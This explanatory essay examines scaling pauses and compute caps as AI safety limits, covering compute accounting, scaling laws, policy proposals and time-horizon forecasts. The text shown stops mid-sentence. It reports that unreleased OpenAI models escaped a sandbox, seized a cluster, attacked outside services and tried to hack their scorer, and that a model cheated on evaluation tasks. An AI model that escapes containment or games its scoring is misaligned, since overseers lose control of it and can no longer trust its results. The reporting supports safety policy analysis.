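# Scaling pauses and compute caps as safety constraints on advanced AI

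## What are a scaling pause and a compute cap, and what would make one reliable?

A scaling pause is a halt to the training of AI systems stronger than those that already exist. One developer can adopt it alone, or all of them can agree to it. A compute cap is a limit on computing power. It may apply to the training of a single system, to the hardware a developer owns, or to the part of that hardware used to make AI more capable. Supporters of these measures expect that AI systems above some level of ability could do catastrophic harm, through misuse or because people lose control of them, and would rather nobody built such a system until somebody knows how to keep it safe. Both measures are forms of pacing, the deliberate slowing of progress at the frontier (the most capable systems of the day).

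Even a popular, inexpensive pause or cap could fail as a safety measure. Its effectiveness depends largely on how closely an AI system's abilities track the amount of computing used to develop it.

### Compute, and what developers spend it on

"Compute" can mean either the chips that do the calculating or the calculating itself. The calculating is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the compute used in a training run to the distance a car travels, which makes FLOP/s the equivalent of the car's speed.

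Our World in Data, a statistics publisher, gives the highest current estimate of training compute as about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick for AI hardware, has a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If chips run at a third of their peak speed, a training run of that size would take about 330,000 H100s a hundred days. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

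Most figures for training compute are outsiders' estimates. When a developer publishes no total, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* estimates it from details such as the type of chip and the hours it ran. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took far less. This was lower than most people expected (reported in Chinese by IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The largest Claude models could still have used more, as a commenter pointed out under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post on the disclosure.

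A frontier developer uses only a small part of its compute for final training runs. It also does trial runs at various sizes, generates artificial training data, and trains whole models that it never releases, all of which count as experiment compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with final training runs accounting for 9.6%. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. These estimates measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of actual FLOP.

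Inference compute is the compute used to run a finished model for its users. A single answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but a popular model gives an enormous number of answers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had compute equivalent to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that over that year it used roughly half its compute for research and development and half for inference.

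### Scaling laws and effective compute

A language model begins its training, in the stage that developers call pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text over and over across a vast collection of documents. Its loss is a measure of how wrong those predictions are. Researchers found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises, provided that the model and its dataset grow in step. Such a curve is a scaling law, and it usually has the form

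L = E + a/Cᵇ

where L is the loss, C the training compute, E a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b constants that researchers fit to the results of real runs. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains. Progress along the curve is dependable and expensive.

Policymakers took an interest because the relationship between compute and loss is dependable. If compute determines loss, and loss tracks ability, then a regulator who knows the size of a planned training run can estimate how capable the model will be before training begins, which no test of a finished model can do.

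Loss is an unreliable guide to a model's abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Smaller versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is steady. The article replies that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since a sum is either correct or it isn't. Loss also leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining. Developers go on to use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success, and Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage.

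The curve also shifts as better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Software progress is usually measured by how much the required compute falls each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software. If a cap is set at 10²⁶ FLOP and a new method halves the compute needed for any given result, a run at the cap produces a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the old method. Effective compute has then doubled even though every developer has obeyed the cap. A second such method would double it again. Epoch AI estimates that software efficiency actually grows roughly tenfold a year, with very wide uncertainty.

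Frontier progress on pretraining loss, the measure that scaling laws describe, has recently sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year since 2022, but from February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. More compute and better methods both lower loss, and a loss curve alone cannot show how much each contributed. McCandlish, speaking of Anthropic's own models, gave algorithms much of the credit for recent gains, though he still called compute an important foundation.

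### Why policymakers reach for compute

Even if ability also depends on methods and data, a government would find these harder to restrict than chips. Methods and datasets can be copied at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out four properties that make compute easier to govern.

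Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable because a seller can refuse to supply chips and the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer. It is quantifiable because chips and operations can be counted, whereas there is no unit for the quality of an idea. Its supply is also concentrated, because chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits each depend on a handful of firms. A rule that binds those firms therefore reaches nearly everyone.

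Sastry and colleagues also list weaknesses. Progress in algorithms and hardware weakens any fixed limit, some narrow but dangerous models need little compute, and restrictions give people a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain. The four properties also apply to large concentrations of hardware, so they help less as the training run needed to produce a dangerous model gets smaller.

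### Five kinds of limit

Writers use "pause", "cap" and "threshold" loosely, and they often use an argument that holds for one kind of limit to support another. There are five kinds to distinguish.

**A full halt** stops the training of any system more capable than those that already exist, however little compute the training would take. Because it restricts capability, someone has to define "more capable" and test for it. Some proposed pauses are narrower. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop only training runs above a compute threshold.

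**A cap on the size of a training run** sets a maximum number of FLOP for producing one model. It doesn't limit experiments, inference, or better methods. It also needs a rule for which computation counts, and there is no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, while the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Under the narrower count, a developer could shift work into uncounted stages.

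**A cap on hardware** limits how many chips a developer may own or connect. It applies to experiments and inference as well as training, but it limits only the speed of computation, so a developer can still complete a large training run by taking longer. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ FLOP/s as the sort of figure that regulatory proposals use for a cluster, which is about 100,000 H100s. At a third of peak speed, those chips would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in five weeks, and in a year they would perform slightly more computation than the estimated total for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. A hardware cap on those five alone would therefore probably leave most of the world's AI compute uncapped.

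**A cap on the share of compute used for capability research** leaves the hardware in place but moves chips to safety work or serving customers. Some of the necessary bookkeeping exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three measures the company proposes to make public. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). However, capping the share doesn't cap the amount of compute used for capability research if the total keeps growing. Anthropic's compute spending is rising about fourfold a year, according to You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A company growing at that rate could halve the share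 it gives to capability research and still spend twice as much on it a year later.

**A legal threshold** is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on duties such as reporting and testing, but may continue. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating such a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". The same number in FLOP can be good enough for a threshold and far too high for a cap, because a threshold that misses a dangerous model fails to trigger an inspection, while a cap that misses one fails to prevent its training, which is the cap's only purpose.

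### What "reliable" means

A limit is reliable, in the sense that matters for safety, if it keeps a specified dangerous capability from appearing, for a stated time and with stated confidence, even when developers want to get round it. Write M(t) for the ability of the strongest AI system anywhere at time t, D for the dangerous level, T for the length of the promise and ε for the risk of failure that people are willing to accept. The limit is reliable if

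P( M(t) < D for every t up to T ) ≥ 1 − ε

The definition is hard to meet because M(t) is a maximum, and a single developer can push it past the limit. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of staying below D for the whole period, the chance that all ten do is about 60%.

The probability also has to account for people who try to evade the constraint. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example for a limit on how low a model's perplexity, which is loss on another scale, can go. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that real text contains. It would pass any such limit, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder to catch. In some cases, such as a switch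 to a different training objective, it might be unclear whether the developer was cheating.

Slowing progress on average is a much weaker property. Suppose a dangerous system would arrive in 12 months without a limit. With one, it has an 80% chance of taking 36 months and a 20% chance of still arriving in 12 because some developer finds a way around the limit. The average arrival time rises from 12 months to 31, which is a large gain, but anyone who relied on the limit to hold for two years would face a one-in-five chance of disaster. A safety constraint is meant to prevent such early arrivals, and an estimate of average delay gives little information about how likely they are.

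Larsen and colleagues' assessment of the perplexity limit illustrates how a cap could have one of the two properties without the other. They favour the limit because it would slow development. But they also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build still stronger systems despite the limit. During the delay, developers would also go on discovering better methods that they could not yet use at full scale, and could catch up quickly if the limit were lifted or one of them broke it. The field calls this potential for rapid progress an overhang. Larsen and colleagues accept this drawback because they think an overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. That is a reasonable case for using the limit to delay development,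 but not for dropping other safeguards on the assumption that the ceiling will hold.

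## Who has proposed pauses or caps, and how does the argument run?

Some proposals to limit AI development would stop scaling, the practice of training each new generation of models with more compute than the last. Others would cap it, and the ones that leading AI companies support would only slow it.

### Proposals to stop scaling

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The letter set no compute limit in FLOP and gave no test for "more powerful", and no leading laboratory paused.

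The institute's 2025 letter replaced the fixed period with conditions. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people have signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

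Neither letter explains how a halt would work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is about a thousandth of the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, and a quarter of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI models.

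The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they want to do it here because better algorithms would otherwise undo the compute limit. By the estimate they use, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

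Together, the 10²⁴ cap and the research ban amount to a halt, which Scher and colleagues expect to last for decades if necessary. It would end once researchers had a trusted solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. The United States and China would lead the coalition, because a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they warned that new methods could weaken it and that the political will did not exist.

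### Proposals to cap it

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for hard limits on computation in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023). *Keep the Future Human*, the longer essay that followed, gives his current numbers in its chapter *How to not build AGI*. Under his proposal, governments would forbid any model whose output draws on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total and stop any model from running faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Both limits are starting points that governments could adjust. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

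An appendix to Aguirre's Keep the Future Human also sets out which compute counts toward the ceiling. A fine-tuned model inherits all the compute of the model it started from, and a distilled model inherits the compute of the larger model whose output it learned from. Trial runs that people judge and discard do not count. These rules would prevent a developer from getting under the ceiling by training a giant model and releasing a small copy.

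The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 94% of Aguirre's ceiling, so the ceiling would probably constrain the next large model, and might already constrain this one if synthetic data added enough to the total. Aguirre's ceiling is still a thousand times higher than MIRI's because the two proposals have different aims. Aguirre expects his ceilings to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He calls them a blunt tool against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at everything, and doubts they would prevent a disruptive AGI unless they were set very low. For that he relies on strict legal liability and on licences that developers would have to earn by showing their systems are safe. He also expects the ceilings to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper, and thinks better algorithms may force governments to lower them or may make compute irrelevant.

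A ban on new data centres is a cruder kind of cap, which limits the growth of hardware but not how developers use the chips they already have. Running at a third of their peak speed, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about three weeks, so a construction ban would still allow very large training runs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls the idea potentially "draconian" and objects that it would also deny new compute to every other use of AI.

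### Proposals to slow it

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other frontier companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories were concerned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab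 Employee Open Letter*.

One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow down now, and sets out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, so that they can check safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
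2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei says that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He considers today's models good subjects for study, and believes an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk.

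He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident at OpenAI.

According to IFP, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, in July 2026. They took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and launched joint attacks on outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Amodei adds that the targets were unrelated to the agents' task, that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and that they tried to hack the system that scored their work. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents.

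The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though this is one executive's forecast. The incident is firm evidence only that a leading company failed to contain models it had already trained. It supports stronger safeguards more directly than it supports limits on training, because a limit that began the following month would not have removed those models.

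The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI development, responded to the employees' letter in August. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains four options for American regulation:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models, including internal ones, for example because they must spend all their compute on serving outside customers.
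- **Compulsory shares of compute.** Companies devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results and code they publish, which leaves about 5% for making AI more capable.
- **Older models for research.** Companies may use an AI model to help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A ceiling on risk.** Independent assessors estimate the danger that each company's work creates, and the company must stay below a set level, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

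The group would introduce the four measures roughly in this order and use only one of the middle two. Only the pause would stop scaling, and the group treats it as a stopgap. The compute shares are a cap. The other two would slow development by amounts that depend on how much a company relies on new AI models for research, or on how dangerous assessors think its work is.

### The argument in five premises

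To treat a pause or cap as a dependable safety constraint, and not only as a way to gain time, a government would have to accept an argument with five premises:

1. Above some level of capability, people cannot rely on other safeguards.
2. Capability rises little without more compute.
3. The systems that exist when the limit starts are safe enough to keep.
4. Inspectors can check compliance.
5. Governments can hold the limit long enough for it to be of use.

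Premise 1 is the reason for wanting a limit. If it is false, a limit might still hold, but developers could manage the danger in other ways. Premises 2 to 5 are the reasons for expecting the limit to work, and all four must be true for it to do so.

Suppose that AI becomes catastrophically dangerous at a level that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach with today's methods, and that every government bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for five years. With today's methods, the ban leaves a tenfold margin. If premise 2 is false, and better methods cut the compute requirement threefold a year, the margin is gone in a little over two years. If premise 3 is false, a company finished training a model with 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP the month before the ban, and the ban allows it to keep running. If premise 4 is false, a developer splits a 10²⁷ FLOP run among data centres that no inspector visits. If premise 5 is false,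 a new government withdraws its country from the ban after a year, and developers there, who have kept buying chips, complete the run within weeks. Any one of these failures would allow the dangerous system to exist before the five years are up.

Confidence in the conclusion must therefore be lower than confidence in any single premise. Someone who is 90% sure of premise 2, and 90% sure of each later premise given the ones before it, should be only about 66% sure that the limit will work.

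The stricter terms in the MIRI draft make sense as protection against these failures. The draft bans research because premise 2 is doubtful, and sets a low ceiling because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes. Consolidating chips makes compliance easier to check. Global membership is meant to stop a country outside the agreement from making it pointless. Each added term makes the limit more dependable if governments carry it out, but also gives them more to disagree about when negotiating it.

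*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reduces the technical part of the argument to two conditions: training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models that developers can train below the threshold must remain harmless. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a dangerous successor, or if somebody could modify it to do so. This definition makes Premise 3 much harder to satisfy than one that covers only what an existing model could do by itself.

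### Where the disagreements lie

Scher and colleagues argue that the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence until researchers have dealt with the catastrophic risks. They point out that developers still cannot stop users from getting round the restrictions on current models, or stop the models from lying and exploiting flaws in their tasks. They argue that companies that cannot solve these easier problems are unlikely to solve the harder ones in time, and that a failure with superintelligence could be permanent. They add that society does not accept even a 10% chance of catastrophe from any other technology. The evidence on current models is good, but the step to superintelligence is an extrapolation, and the 10% figure comes from surveys and expert opinion. Someone who accepts both the extrapolation and the figure still needs premises 2 to 5 to conclude that a halt would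 reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

IFP would rather prepare to slow down than commit to it. Its August 2026 assessment of the employees' letter found empirical support for the claim that AI research is becoming automated, but only qualitative arguments about how dangerous this would be and whether pacing is a good response. IFP proposes an "if-then" policy in which experts would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff into spreading existing AI or into research that makes further automation safer. Progress might still be much faster than it is today. In the meantime, IFP wants preparations that would be worthwhile even if the danger proves small, such as at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards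 and Innovation and a data centre built so that outsiders can fully verify what its chips are doing.

The two positions differ mainly on whether a warning would come in time. An if-then policy works only if somebody can recognise the threshold before a model is far past it, and Scher and colleagues say the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Barnett argues that the option to act can disappear as chips spread, algorithms improve and companies train models that nobody can prove they have deleted. Both camps still want governments to develop ways to track chips and verify their use now, so a government undecided between them could start with that work.

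Amodei wants companies to slow down now, but he rejects a halt. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes developers can build it safely if they make the right choices. In effect, he rejects the strong form of premise 1, since he thinks other safeguards can be good enough if developers have time to build them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely and supports the employees' letter, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

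Other critics doubt that there is an emergency. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he sees no real cause for concern, and that AI writing more code shows only that it is helpful. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, calls the talk of self-improvement a "hype train". Pretraining loss has fallen sharply since February 2026, which suggests that something has changed, but this does not show that AI helping to build AI caused the fall.

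Some people take the danger seriously but think a slowdown is unachievable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes what Anthropic has in mind as an extremely complex form of arms control, since well-resourced laboratories in several countries would all have to agree. This objection casts doubt on premises 4 and 5, and it applies even more strongly to a full halt. Others expect a pause to do harm, such as by letting less careful developers take the lead.

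### Responses since September 2026

Rival executives welcomed Amodei's first essay. In a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same employee-like access. Elon Musk also responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, was less impressed. He noted that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

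The US government's answer was self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document providing for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord refers vaguely to future laws, and Amodei called it only "a start". According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), Trump also backed the construction of more data centres, which puts his administration at odds with anyone who wants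 to ban them.

The accord overlaps with Amodei's first step, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. In his second essay, in November, he tried to get the rest into law. He outlined US legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. The legislation would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. Internationally, he could point to a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House had arranged that autumn.

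Britain has proposed the broadest new agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, none of which is a pause or a limit on compute. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

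Burnham had asked the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, to publish its briefing to him on the same day. The institute judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. This is official support for a cautious version of premise 1. A lack of proof that safeguards will work is weaker than proof that they will fail, but it is enough to make relying on them risky. Burnham's proposed guardrails would help governments judge how large the risk is, but would let developers keep scaling in the meantime.

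## What happens to AI capability when compute stops growing?

Premise 2 holds that capability rises little without more compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model that can estimate how much it would rise. They were considering a slowdown that might happen without any law. Epoch AI, for instance, expects investors to fund growth in tenfold steps instead of making one enormous bet, with each step taking longer than the last. The same equations apply if a government imposes the slowdown.

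The model's measure of ability is time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, developed the measure. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes.

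From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months (196 days, according to METR 2026). Developers' total research and development compute also grew at a roughly constant rate over those years.

### How the model works

Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming that time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency that developers have gained from better software, and F is whatever function turns effective compute into time horizon.

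They then need a rule for how A improves, and take a standard one from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Software's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where A is the level of software and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ sets how strongly more experiments speed up software progress, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. The growth rate holds steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run software grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If experiment compute stops growing, each software improvement still makes the next one harder to find, so software's growth rate falls toward zero.

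Putting the two parts together, and assuming that training and experiment compute grow in step, gives the main equation. Writing g(X) for the growth rate of X:

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(E + C)

γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the software stays the same. Inside the brackets, the 1 represents the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β represents the indirect effect of more experiments. If γ and λ/β are constants, the growth rate of time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth.

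Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, so ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. They use 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the two effects in the brackets almost equal. A cap on the size of training runs stops training compute (C) from growing but doesn't limit experiment compute (E). If experiment compute kept growing, software would keep improving too, and the time horizon would still double about every 14 months instead of every seven. The limit would have to cover experiments as well to bring growth close to a halt.

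### How well the evidence supports it

Models in the same family share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute. If γ is constant, a plot of log time horizon against log training compute should therefore be a straight line, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with 30 data points from two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

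A single shared slope fitted well, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit), although the trend levelled off somewhat at the top. Part of the levelling may have occurred because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text, which changed the balance between data and model size as the models grew. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, R² rose to 0.949. They don't consider the result decisive, since it covers only two model families and still shows some sign of diminishing returns. If returns do diminish, a compute slowdown delays progress more. In a version of their model that includes diminishing returns, OpenAI's expected slowdown delays a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two.

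Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different irregularity in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth up to 2025 may have come from crossing this easier range, in which case the historical trend overstates what the same growth in compute would achieve now. Outside this range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the straight line that a constant γ requires.

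The Llama and Qwen test compares models with the same software, so it can't show whether experiment compute drives software progress, which is the second half of the model. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it does, and they acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would speed up progress on a fixed supply of compute.

### A forecast, and what has happened since

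Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Their model predicts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implied. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown.

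The dates already look too late. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to the account of it in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5 onward, it would have reached 40 hours in about January 2028, some 16 months after GPT-6 Astra came out.

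Long time horizons are hard to measure, so the new doubling time is less certain than the old one. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on its previous set of tasks, and it has since added longer tasks. Estimates also depend on how cheating is scored. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June, had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if its cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Faisal notes that models still do worse than people on work that requires judgement.

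Even so, a fall in the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is hard to reconcile with the model. If time horizon grows in strict proportion to compute, the growth rate of compute should have roughly doubled too. But Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown at a steady fivefold a year since 2020. Growth in experiment compute may have sped up without outsiders noticing. Otherwise, software has been improving faster than the model predicts, perhaps because developers found unusually good methods or because AI systems now do some of the research.

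### If compute stopped growing altogether

Whitfill and colleagues don't work out the case of zero growth, which is the one that matters most for a hardware freeze. The main equation gives a simple answer, that time horizon eventually stops growing as well. An appendix to the paper has a less severe version in which software progress also depends on human researchers. Research input becomes E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the number of staff and α is labour's share of the input. With compute frozen, only the labour term is left:

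g(Y) = γ × (λ/β) × α × g(L)

The appendix uses 0.454 for γ, 0.95 for λ/β and 0.67 for α. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year, so g(L) is ln 1.6, or 0.47. Multiplying these four values gives a growth rate of 0.136 a year, which means the time horizon doubles about every five years.

The value of α appears to be a slip. Whitfill and colleagues take it from a 2025 article for Epoch AI by Ho and Whitfill, in which 0.67 is the share of *compute*. Ho and Whitfill got it from OpenAI's 2024 budget: about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries puts compute's share at 59%, a more careful count puts it at about 75%, and 0.67 is the midpoint. Their growth figures confirm this reading. Software efficiency was growing at 1.1 a year, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85, and

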